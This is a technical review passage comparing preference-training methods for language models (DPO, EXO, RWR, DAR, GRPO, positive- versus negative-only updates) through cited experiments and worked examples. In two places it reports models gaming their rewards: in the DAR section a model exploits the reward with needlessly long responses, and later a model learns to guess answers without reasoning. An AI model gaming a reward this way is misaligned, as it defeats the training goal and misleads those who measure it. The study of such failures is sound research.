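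### Which KL does DPO minimise?

Sources disagree about which direction of KL DPO minimises, partly because they use the same terms differently. Ji and colleagues say that DPO minimises the forward KL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats this as fact and calls forward KL "the wrong direction". Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, call DPO a reverse-KL method, but their "reverse KL" averages over the target, which most authors call forward KL. They note in a footnote that their convention differs from that of Ji and colleagues, so these two papers agree on the mathematics.

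Tajwar and colleagues call DPO mode-seeking, though not a reverse-KL method, because they expect most of the probability taken from dispreferred responses to go to responses that are already most likely under the model. In the three-response example, pushing down A alone raises B's score by 0.25 and C's by only 0.05. But a DPO step on a pair that prefers C to A also pushes up C, which lowers B's score by 0.25. If each response has its own score, the two effects cancel and B's score does not change. The argument applies when the dispreferred response is pushed down alone, or more strongly than the preferred one is pushed up, but DPO always gives the two equal weight.

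The forward-KL claim rests on the many-response theorem of Ji and colleagues, and with only two responses DPO's average behaviour can be quite different. Take pairs drawn from the reference model in the three-response example, with raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so the average DPO step changes each score in proportion to

π_ref(y) · average over y′ from π_ref of [ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − 1/2 ]

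When reward differences are modest, σ is nearly linear, and this is close to the first reverse-KL step, which is π_ref(y) times the difference between y's reward and the average reward. Scaled so that A falls by 0.49, the DPO step raises B by 0.33 and C by 0.16, which almost exactly matches the reverse-KL step and is very different from the forward-KL step.

The resemblance between offline DPO and reverse-KL steps may not last as training proceeds, because a reverse-KL step weights each response by its current probability under the model, while offline DPO keeps the frequencies in its dataset. If the preference pairs came from other models, even the first step can differ.

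The final fit also depends on the scale of the rewards, as well as the direction of the KL term. In the earlier example, the model cannot tell two prompts apart. With a reference model that gives each response a probability of one third, and with rewards that scale with β so that the targets stay fixed, DPO gives the wrong answer 15% of the time if β = 0.25, 24% if β = 1 and 33% if β = 5. When β is small, the rewards are close together, raters disagree often, and DPO lands near the reverse-KL fit. When β is large, the labels are almost consistent, and DPO does slightly worse than the forward-KL fit. The strongest argument for reverse KL on unfamiliar prompts therefore applies to DPO only under some conditions.

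Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a more extreme example. They prove that DPO minimises a KL divergence between true and modelled preference probabilities, weighted by how often each comparison appears in the data. They also call this divergence "reverse-KL", although the true probabilities are its first argument. If the model can express the true reward, DPO finds the ideal policy. Otherwise, the result depends on which responses the dataset compares.

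In their example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, where θ is its only parameter, and training starts at θ = 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. To fit them, DPO increases θ, which also makes the second response less likely, even though it has the highest reward. The average reward falls below its starting value.

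A forward-KL or reverse-KL step from θ = 0 would avoid this mistake. Both would decrease θ, because the tilted target gives the second response more probability than the first. DPO is best described as a logistic regression on pairs. It can resemble either KL fit, but on unbalanced data it can move in the opposite direction from both.

### EXO: the same pairs with the KL reversed

Efficient exact optimisation (EXO), the method that Ji and colleagues propose as a remedy, comes closer to isolating the direction. It can train on DPO's own preference pairs. Let u be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, so that σ(u) is the model's probability of the recorded preference. EXO replaces the hard label with a probability of 1 − ε for the winner and ε for the loser, where ε is small, and minimises

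EXO loss = σ(u) · log(σ(u)/(1 − ε)) + (1 − σ(u)) · log((1 − σ(u))/ε)

This is the KL divergence from the model's preference probabilities to the labels. Swapping its arguments gives DPO with softened labels, which becomes ordinary DPO as ε goes to zero. Both losses push the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down with equal weight, so comparing them reverses the direction of the KL while keeping the negative gradient roughly constant.

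The two methods weight the pairs differently. A gradient step increases u with a strength of

DPO with softened labels: 1 − ε − σ(u)

EXO: σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) · [ log((1 − ε)/ε) − u ]

With ε = 0.01, a pair at u = 0 gets a strength of 0.49 from DPO and 1.15 from EXO. At u = −4, where the model has the pair badly wrong, the strengths are 0.97 and 0.15. DPO therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong, while EXO gives them very little. The two-response calculation showed the same pattern. Every pair starts at u = 0, so when both methods train on the same data, their first steps have exactly the same direction and differ only in size.

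Ji and colleagues tested both methods on Reddit summaries and on helpful dialogue with Pythia-2.8B. They also tested the versions with K responses scored by a learned reward model. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to that of the SFT starting model at these rates:

| Method | Training signal | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 83.0% | 73.0% |
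| DPO, K responses | Reward model | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| EXO, K responses | Reward model | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| PPO | Reward model | 77.0% | 66.5% |

EXO beat the matching version of DPO by a large margin in all four comparisons. All four DPO and EXO losses have a negative gradient, so the absence of one cannot explain the gaps. This is probably the best evidence that the direction of the fit matters in its own right.

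In a separate task of writing positive film reviews, the K-response version of DPO with K = 4 had a better trade-off between reward and KL than ordinary DPO, but the trade-off got worse again with K = 8. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign of forward-KL behaviour, since a larger K brings the loss closer to a true forward KL. For one test prompt, they estimated the probabilities each trained model gave to 256 responses from the SFT model. DPO gave too much probability to the unlikely responses, while EXO followed the ideal policy closely among the likely ones.

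EXO's advantage over DPO may not come from the direction of the KL, though. The experiments used the same β for both, but EXO's gradient can be more than twice as large at the start, so EXO may simply have been trained more aggressively. The softened labels also give EXO a finite target for u, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap. A better control would be DPO with the same softened labels and a separately tuned learning rate. PPO, whose objective is also a reverse KL, did nine points worse on dialogue than the K-response version of DPO, which would be hard to explain if direction were decisive.

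### One explanation or two?

Negative gradients and reverse KL overlap because a reverse-KL fit usually contains push-downs. When training estimates the fit from the model's own samples, the gradient step is

average over y from π of [ log(π\*(y|x)/π(y|x)) + c ] · ∇log π(y|x)

where c can be any constant, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own distribution. With c = 0, every response that the model produces more often than the target would gets a negative coefficient. In this form, a reverse-KL fit is also a method with negative gradients.

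But in an example with a few responses, a large enough c makes every coefficient positive without changing the average step. At the start of training, setting c to log Z(x) turns the bracket into r/β. Raising each sample's likelihood in proportion to its reward, with no push-downs, then takes the same average step as reverse KL. Whether there are explicit push-downs therefore depends on how training estimates the average step from samples, not on the KL direction of that step. The K-response loss discussed earlier also shows this independence, since it has push-downs but approaches a forward KL.

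This implies that RWR and DPO did not start out with opposite KL directions in the text-to-video experiment. Furuta and colleagues' version of RWR used the reward itself as the weight. With exact likelihoods and unlimited samples, its first step would be in the same direction as a reverse-KL step, though possibly of a different size. DPO on pairs from the same videos would take nearly the same step if reward differences were modest. The diffusion losses only approximate likelihoods, and the methods can diverge later, so this does not rule out an effect of KL direction.

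The explanations therefore make different predictions. If negative gradients matter independently of KL direction, they should help most when a small sample gives a poor estimate of the average step, for instance because good and bad responses share most of their features. KL direction, if it matters independently, should still make a difference with plentiful samples, because it affects the order in which probability moves and the errors a model makes when it cannot match its target. The negative gradient explains the gap between RWR and DPO more directly, because DPO always has one but is a reverse-KL fit only approximately and under particular conditions.

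## The case for data and fresh samples

Furuta and colleagues suggested two explanations based on the loss, negative gradients and KL direction, but they also argued that neither RWR nor DPO is better in principle. Their argument starts from the tilted target that the two algorithms share. Tajwar and colleagues point out that the usual fine-tuning methods would all find the same optimal policy if they had full coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation. On this view, a gap between RWR and DPO comes from having too few samples, or samples from the wrong distribution.

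The argument is stronger when the samples are fresh, because subtracting a constant from every reward then leaves the average update unchanged. Suppose correct responses score r = 1 and wrong ones r = −1, so that training explicitly pushes the wrong ones down. Let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Then r = 2c − 1, and

average over y from π of r · ∇log π(y|x) = 2 · average over y from π of c · ∇log π(y|x)

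The right-hand side only imitates correct responses. Removing the push-down halves the average step without changing its direction, so a higher learning rate can compensate. The push-down still affects how much individual steps vary around the average, but this matters less as the number of samples grows.

### How resampling changes RWR

When the trained model generates each new batch, every exact round of RWR with exponential weights multiplies its probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds, the model is

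π_n(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(n · r(x, y)/β)

A single round with β/n has the same target as n rounds with β. Resampling would therefore have no advantage over a smaller β if samples were unlimited, but the difference can be very large when they are limited.

Suppose a response consists of ten separate choices, the reference model gets each one right 10% of the time, and the reward is the number of right choices. A perfect response then has a probability of one in ten billion under the reference model. If β is set so that each right choice triples a sample's weight, every round triples the odds of getting a choice right, from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1, 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1. After five rounds the model gets all ten right about 70% of the time. Batches of 1,000 samples are enough to roughly reproduce this improvement, because each batch contains many responses a little better than its average.

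To reach the same target in one offline round, each right choice would have to multiply a response's weight by 243. The best of 5,000 samples from the reference model usually has only five or six right choices, and with such steep weights the model would be trained on almost nothing else. Repeated positive-only steps can therefore reach responses that are out of reach in practice for one offline round.

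The example depends on partial credit and on the model's ability to combine good choices from different samples. If only perfect responses earned credit, every sample in the first batch would almost certainly get the same weight, so training would not favour any sample over the others.

With accept-or-reject labels, a first round that fits exactly removes every rejected response, so further rounds change nothing. Later rounds can help only by correcting an imperfect fit, so any real gain from RWR's second round of video training must have come from that correction.

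### Where fresh samples help

Tajwar and colleagues varied how fresh the samples were. In their language-model runs, the model generated a batch of B responses, a reward model scored them, and the model then trained on the batch once, 64 responses at a time. With B = 64, every step used responses from the current model. With B = 256, the last step in each batch used responses from a model three steps old. The reward model was trained on the same preference pairs that offline methods use, so the fresh responses added no new human judgements.

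Fresher samples helped when the reward peaked far from the reference model. In the bandit task with a rare best token, best-of-N learned faster and reached a higher reward with small, frequent batches. In Min Length, PPO improved faster with batch sizes of 64 or 128 than with 192 or 256, and the gaps were larger in Skew Length. RWR and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, showed similar trends, and both also did better with fresher samples on AlpacaFarm. In Mode Length, where the reference model already produces the best lengths, batch size hardly mattered, and runs with the freshest samples were sometimes unstable.

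Samples do not have to be perfectly fresh. In Min Length, best-of-N did better with two gradient steps on each batch than with one, though too many steps made it worse. PPO still worked with eight, probably because it ignores samples whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them.

Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO and IPO on fresh pairs, ranked by the reward model. The bandit column below gives the reward, with IPO as the contrastive method. The other columns give response length, where shorter is better, with DPO instead.

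| Method | Bandit, rare best token | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The bandit and Skew Length results suggest that fresh samples and negative gradients work better together than either does alone. The method with both did better than offline DPO or IPO, which use only negative gradients, and on-policy RWR, which uses only fresh samples. In Min Length, fresh samples cut DPO's training time from 1.3 hours to 0.4 but did not improve its performance.

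The Min Length result for on-policy RWR fits poorly with the view that the data determine the outcome. Even with fresh samples and 15.5 hours of training, on-policy RWR did far worse than offline DPO. The averages are noisy, with a reported uncertainty of 36.7 for RWR in Min Length and 14.0 for offline DPO in Skew Length, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 64 tokens. Equal average steps do not rule out such a gap, because methods can still differ in how many samples they need before their steps resemble the average.

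In some reasoning tasks, the starting model may already be close enough to the target that repeated sampling is unnecessary. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly reranks tokens to which the base model already gives high probability, at a few points where that model is uncertain. Its method, ReasonMaxxer, applies contrastive training at those points, using the base model's own responses. It matched or exceeded models trained with reinforcement learning on maths benchmarks, with orders of magnitude less data and computation. This is evidence against the need for constant resampling, but not for positive-only training, because ReasonMaxxer is contrastive.

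### Imitating only the good fresh samples

Maths problems with checkable answers allow a more direct test of whether fresh samples can replace negative gradients. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) compares several methods on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000. The simplest, RAFT, samples four responses to each problem, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with SFT. This is on-policy RWR with a weight of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. RAFT++ adds PPO's correction for samples from a slightly older version of the model, and its clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model.

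These are average accuracies on three maths benchmarks:

| Method | Use of wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Ignores them | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Ignores them | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Pushes them down | 48.8% | – |
| Reinforce | Pushes them down | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Pushes them down | 52.5% | 26.9% |
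| GRPO | Pushes them down | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Reinforce is the closest match for RAFT++, because it uses the same correction and clipping but gives wrong responses a reward of −1. With fresh samples, their average updates should point in the same direction, but penalising wrong responses made the results worse with both models. RAFT also beat iterative DPO, which trains on newly sampled pairs. The DPO runs used a different codebase, so some of that gap may come from the implementation.

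Xiong and colleagues trace much of Reinforce's trouble to problems for which all four sampled responses are wrong. Reinforce then only lowers the probability of those responses, with no correct one to raise. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, all four responses will be wrong in about two thirds of its groups. Leaving out such problems improved the training reward more than any other single change.

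GRPO subtracts the average reward for each problem, so groups of all-wrong answers contribute nothing to its update. Xiong and colleagues consider this its main advantage over Reinforce, but one of their own experiments fits that explanation badly: subtracting the average in Reinforce also gives all-wrong groups a weight of zero, yet it did not improve the reward.

Negative samples seemed to help later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. The variety of RAFT++'s responses had fallen quickly, leaving fewer new solutions to discover. Raising the upper clipping limit preserved more variety and improved RAFT++'s later results, so some of the benefit of negative samples may be achievable without them.

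Weighted regression has also returned as a way to train general assistants. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, proposed a method called DAR, which samples several responses from the current model π_t, scores them and minimises

DAR loss = −average over y from π_t of (π_ref(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^α · exp(A(x, y)/β) · log π(y|x)

The advantage A is a response's reward minus the average reward of the responses to the same prompt, rescaled across the batch. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) renamed the method Dual-regularized Advantage Regression in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. The loss above uses the 2026 notation, and the 2025 version differs only in how the constants are written.

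The weights in DAR cannot be negative, because each is a power of a probability ratio multiplied by an exponential, with the product capped, usually at 20. A response with a negative advantage gets a small weight, but the loss still raises its likelihood. With β = 0.05, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average gets an exponential factor of 20, which is the usual cap, while one the same distance below average gets 0.05. If the probability-ratio factor is near 1, DAR is therefore close to SFT on the better-than-average responses.

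The first factor stops resampling from sharpening the target indefinitely. If the scale of the rewards stayed fixed, repeated exact rounds would approach the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/(αβ)). With α = 0.1, this tilt is ten times as strong as that from one round. With α = 0, the factor disappears and each round re-tilts the current model, as in plain resampled RWR. The 2026 paper reports that in this setting the model learned to exploit the reward by writing needlessly long responses, and that 8% of its outputs lacked an end marker.

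In the first set of experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with feedback from Qwen2-72B-Instruct. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's on 1,000 test prompts for each task. The 2025 paper reports these win rates:

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| On-policy DPO | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
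| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| SFT on the best of several fresh samples | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the average of the others, so it pushes down the probability of the worse ones. DAR beat it on all three tasks without pushing any responses down. Plain SFT on the best fresh samples nearly matched DAR on summaries, which suggests that the exact weights matter little there. SFT's summaries were also much longer, averaging 409 characters against 250 for DAR and 162 for RLOO, and a judge biased towards detail may have favoured both positive-only methods, SFT and DAR. On helpfulness, however, DAR's responses were slightly shorter than RLOO's and much shorter than on-policy DPO's.

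On-policy DPO also differed from DAR in its form of feedback, since DPO learned from the annotator's choices between pairs of responses and DAR from the annotator's scores for single responses. He and colleagues found that scores agreed with human preferences more often than pairwise choices did, for example 75.0% of the time against 71.4% for summaries with this annotator. RLOO and PPO used the same scores as DAR.

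The 2026 paper added GRPO, which averaged 85.2% across the three tasks against DAR's 92.4%. Many of the paper's other scores are identical to those in the 2025 paper, and the lead researchers are the same, so these results are not an independent replication. In a new experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a different annotator and GPT-5.1 as judge, DAR averaged 82.6%, RLOO 76.7% and GRPO 75.2%. With a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's MT-Bench score from 8.33 to 8.54, compared with 8.43 for GRPO and 8.38 for repeated SFT on the best samples.

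These experiments show that positive-only training on fresh samples can beat strong methods that have a negative gradient. DAR's lead may not be due to the lack of a negative gradient, though, since DAR also regularises the model differently.

### Whose samples the model learns from

Changing the source of the responses can matter more than adding DPO. Sharma, Keh and colleagues gave an early example in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). Developers at the time often trained a model with SFT on responses by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO with GPT-4 choosing the better response in each pair. Adding DPO usually raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points. Sharma and colleagues kept the same prompts but had GPT-4 write the SFT responses. SFT on these responses, without DPO, matched or beat the two-stage method with every base model they tried.

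Much of DPO's apparent benefit came from introducing a stronger model at the second stage. After SFT on GPT-4's responses, DPO brought no significant further gain. But this finding is about imitating a stronger model, which is not an option for developers whose model is already among the best. It also does not always hold, since Geng and colleagues later found datasets on which SFT made a model worse and DPO improved it.

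Training a model on its own samples also disturbs it less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, then measured how much its performance fell on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT at the same performance on the new task, even without a KL penalty.

To find out why, they separated the source of the samples from the sign of the update on the science questions:

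| Method | Samples | Pushes wrong responses down? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fresh, its own | Yes | Low |
| Reinforce with rewards of 1 and 0 | Fresh, its own | No | Low |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | From other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | From another model | No | High |

The two on-policy methods behaved alike, and SimPO resembled SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the reduced forgetting comes from on-policy data rather than negative gradients. They note that concurrent work by Lai and colleagues attributed it to negative examples.

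They also tested whether SFT could do as well with better data. In a small image task, a network had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many sets of labels were equally correct. SFT on the correct labels closest in KL to the network's original predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. The outputs the model learned to produce therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

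Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the closest all-correct distribution is the original model's distribution restricted to correct responses. This is also the target of offline RWR with accept-or-reject weights on samples from the reference model, so in principle a fixed dataset of the model's own responses would give the same protection. Their four-way comparison does not include this case, because both offline methods learned from other models' responses. It therefore gives less evidence on whether samples have to be fresh than on whether they should come from the model itself.

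This limits how much the result can explain about the text-to-video experiment. In that experiment, RWR and DPO both trained on videos generated by the pre-trained model, but RWR did more damage to the model's performance on other captions. Something other than the source of the samples must have caused that difference.

### What the loss still decides on a fixed dataset

The equality between positive-only and push-pull updates breaks down when the samples are old. For samples from the reference model,

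average over y from π_ref of ∇log π(y|x) = −∇KL(π_ref || π)

Adding a positive constant to every weight doesn't change the expected gradient while the model still equals the reference, but once the model has moved, it pulls the model back towards the reference. An offline positive-only loss can be written as a loss with some negative weights plus such a pull. Subtracting a constant so that bad samples get negative weights weakens the pull and lets the model move further from the reference.

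Tajwar and colleagues similarly argue that reusing old samples too often does harm because raising the likelihood of those samples keeps the model close to the older version that produced them. This hinders improvement when good responses are rare under the reference model, but is harmless or even useful when they are common. The offline length tasks fit this explanation, since DPO outperformed RWR only when the best lengths were rare.

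So even if the case for data is right, the choice of loss matters when nobody can collect or score new samples. DAR doesn't help in that situation because it needs responses from the current model, as its developers acknowledge. The main video comparison also used the same fixed dataset for both methods, so the loss may well have mattered there.

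## Do negative updates help on unseen prompts?

Comparing RWR with DPO cannot isolate the effect of negative updates, because the two methods differ in several other ways. Some researchers have instead split the updates of a single training method into a part that raises the probability of good responses and a part that lowers the probability of bad ones, and studied each part separately. Their tests of generalisation range from new problems of a familiar kind to other subjects and other collections of prompts. The models are fairly small, with at most about nine billion parameters, and much of the training was on maths.

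### Training on only right or only wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program scored each answer +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. One run only raised the likelihood of correct answers, which makes it a form of on-policy RWR. Another only lowered the likelihood of wrong answers. Neither run had a KL penalty, so KL regularisation cannot explain any difference between them.

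Their measure was pass@k, the fraction of problems for which at least one of k independent answers is correct. Estimating this from only k answers would be noisy, so they sampled n answers per problem (256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 for Qwen3-4B), counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer, while pass@k with a large k also rewards variety. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@8. A model that solves each problem half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@8 is 99.6%.

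These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH's test problems and two other competitions, with pass@1, pass@8 and pass@256 in each cell:

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 88.4 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 17.9 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 78.9 / 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 84.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 18.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 77.5 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 90.1 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 24.1 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 83.2 / 100.0 |
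| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 / 88.4 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 24.0 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 80.0 / 97.5 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 / 90.2 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 24.7 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 83.1 / 97.5 |

Neither method has a clear advantage when the model gets a single attempt. Negative-only training was 1.6 points ahead on MATH, and positive-only training was ahead by about as much on AMC23 and AIME 2025. A difference appears as the number of attempts, k, increases. Negative-only training matched or beat the untrained model at every k on all three tests. Zhu and colleagues describe positive-only training as falling below the untrained model for k above 8, but this varies by test. It was already behind at k = 4 on MATH and k = 8 on AMC23, while on AIME 2025 it stayed within a point of the untrained model from k = 8 to k = 128.

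The MATH result is the most reliable of the three because the other two test sets are small. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, negative-only training led the untrained model by two problems at k = 256. On AMC23, which has 40, positive-only training failed on three problems that the untrained model solved at least once.

The results for Qwen3-4B are more one-sided. This model can write out long reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Negative-only training brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and its pass@64 to 98.0%, while GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. With its reasoning mode on and no further training, the model scores 94.5% and 97.8%. Positive-only training did not improve the model and clearly lowered its scores on MATH and AMC23. The sign of the update made a large difference even for single answers, though the negative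 updates brought out an ability that the model already had.

Performance also declined after hundreds of steps of negative-only training, which is one reason to keep some positive updates. Weighted-REINFORCE, in the last row of the table, is a compromise that multiplies the reward for correct answers by 0.1. It had the best or joint best score on MATH for every k up to 64 and on AIME 2025 for every k above 1, and its performance did not decline in the same way.

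### Why the two kinds of update differ

In theory, the two runs should not differ, because the earlier calculation with rewards of 1 and −1 implies that their average updates are identical with unlimited fresh samples.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by looking at what happens to individual tokens. Suppose the model has sampled token t in an answer with reward R, and write π_v for the probability of token v at that point. Up to a common positive factor, a gradient step changes the tokens' scores by these amounts:

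sampled token t: R · (1 − π_t)

any other token v: −R · π_v

When R = −1, the score of a token that the model was almost certain to produce hardly changes, because 1 − π_t is close to zero. This protects ordinary grammar and notation, which also appear in wrong answers. The other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the increase goes to the alternatives that were already most likely.

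The following example has four possible answers, each one token long. The third and fourth columns show one step after sampling a particular answer. The last column shows the average step over all the answers the model might sample, which is the same for positive-only and negative-only training.

| Answer | Probability | Raise A | Push down C | Average step, either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.14 |
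| B, correct | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| C, wrong | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.23 |
| D, wrong | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.02 |

On average, both methods raise A's score relative to B's by about 0.03. But the single positive step raises it by 0.95, and the single negative step by only 0.05. With a few samples per problem, positive-only training therefore moves strongly towards whichever correct answer is sampled. That answer is then more likely to be sampled again, so a chance lead can grow until the other correct answer has almost disappeared.

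Training with positive updates differs most from negative-only training on problems the model already solves reliably. If every sampled answer is correct, the positive updates average to zero, but individual updates do not, so the model keeps drifting towards particular solutions. Negative-only training makes no update in this case because there are no incorrect answers to penalise.

This fits the changes in entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are. On the test problems, entropy fell quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to its original level under negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. A bonus for high entropy can also preserve variety, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it penalises tokens simply for being likely and promotes implausible ones. In the example, the bonus would raise D, the unlikely wrong answer, slightly more than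 B.

If sampling noise is the main cause, sampling more answers per problem should narrow the gap between the two runs. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, and other features of their training also break the equality, such as averaging the loss over the length of each answer and clipping the updates. Still, the noise explanation is consistent with the earlier prediction that negative gradients should matter most when a small sample gives a poor estimate of the average step.

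### The same test on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, with three models and a different set of maths problems. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the method that learns from both kinds of answer. The results depended heavily on the model:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either sign alone, but improved more with both. Negative-only training equalled DAPO on pass@32 and did not beat it.
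- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, got worse with either sign alone and improved steadily only with both.
- Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without reasoning under positive-only training. Under negative-only training it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

Tang and colleagues therefore consider the benefit of negative-only training "limited to certain models". They also took about 16 gradient steps on each batch, compared with Zhu and colleagues' four, and the resulting staler samples may have contributed to the failures.

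Tang and colleagues found a pattern much like the one in the text-to-video experiment, where RWR did relatively well on the training prompts and DPO on the held-out ones. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, negative-only training gave lower rewards than positive-only training on the training problems but better results on the validation problems. They conclude that negative samples are "key to preserving generalization". Both runs damaged this model, so negative-only training preserved generalization only in the sense that it did less damage on new problems.

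They also looked for signs of exploration in the answers. Under positive-only training, more of the short word sequences in new answers had already appeared in earlier correct answers. Negative-only training produced more sequences that had never appeared before. But garbled text is also new, so novelty is not always useful.

Changing the balance between positive and negative updates gives clearer evidence than removing one of them. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the weight of either the correct or the wrong answers multiplied by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The ratio of the two weights mattered much more than their absolute size, and the best validation results came from giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones.

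They also tested Weighted-REINFORCE outside maths, on science questions from GPQA and programming problems from LiveCodeBench, after training only on maths:

| Model | GPQA, DAPO | GPQA, Weighted-REINFORCE | LiveCodeBench, DAPO | LiveCodeBench, Weighted-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.6 | 36.2 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 45.8 | 47.4 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 44.6 |

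Putting more weight on wrong answers helped in all six comparisons, including with the two models that negative-only training had harmed. The gains are small (0.7 to 1.6 points), and the reported uncertainties are mostly 0.5 to 1 point. But the consistency of the gains suggests that emphasising negative updates can help with unfamiliar subjects as long as some positive updates remain.

### Which half of DPO moves the model on new prompts?

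These experiments all used fresh samples, whereas DPO in the text-to-video experiment used a fixed dataset. Wang and colleagues studied offline DPO directly, training Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. They measured the two halves of DPO's gradient, as mentioned earlier, using the finished model's answers to new prompts as targets. They call these answers endpoints.

Write x′ for a new prompt, y_end for the finished model's answer to it, and θ for the parameters of an earlier checkpoint. The endpoint loss measures how unlikely that checkpoint finds the final answers, and the endpoint-probing score is an inner product of two gradients:

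L_end(θ) = −average of log π(y_end|x′)

score of a loss L = ∇L_end(θ) · ∇L(θ)

If the score is positive, a small step that reduces L also makes the final answers more likely. To first order, the reduction in endpoint loss is the learning rate times the score. Wang and colleagues compared this prediction with the measured reduction after single steps and found an almost perfect correlation. Because gradients add, the score for DPO is the sum of the scores for its positive and negative halves. The negative half has a positive score when raising the probability of the rejected responses would make the final answers less likely.

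On prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, a collection of requests for help, the negative half at first moved the model away from its final answers, while the positive half moved it towards them. Late in training, the two halves switched directions. With Qwen3-1.7B, they switched between steps 120 and 150. The same reversal appeared when the researchers sampled the final answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token. It did not appear on prompts like the training ones.

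Wang and colleagues suggest that this late effect on unfamiliar prompts may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. The scores alone are not enough to establish this, because late negative updates that moved the model towards worse final answers would also have scored positively.

Their ablations are more informative because they changed the training itself. In one, they trained with only the positive half of the DPO gradient during the early phase, when the negative half's score was negative. In another, they continued training a standard DPO checkpoint with only the negative half, when the positive half's score was negative. Both changes lowered the win rate, as judged by GPT-5.5, on AlpacaEval, whose instructions come from outside UltraFeedback. So a half that pushes the model away from the final answers can still be useful, perhaps because it restrains the other half.

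The early ablation is close to the control that the text-to-video experiment lacked. It keeps DPO's pairs, reference model and formula for weighting the pairs, and removes only the push-down on rejected responses. It is good evidence that the push-down itself contributes to DPO's performance on new instructions, at least early in training.

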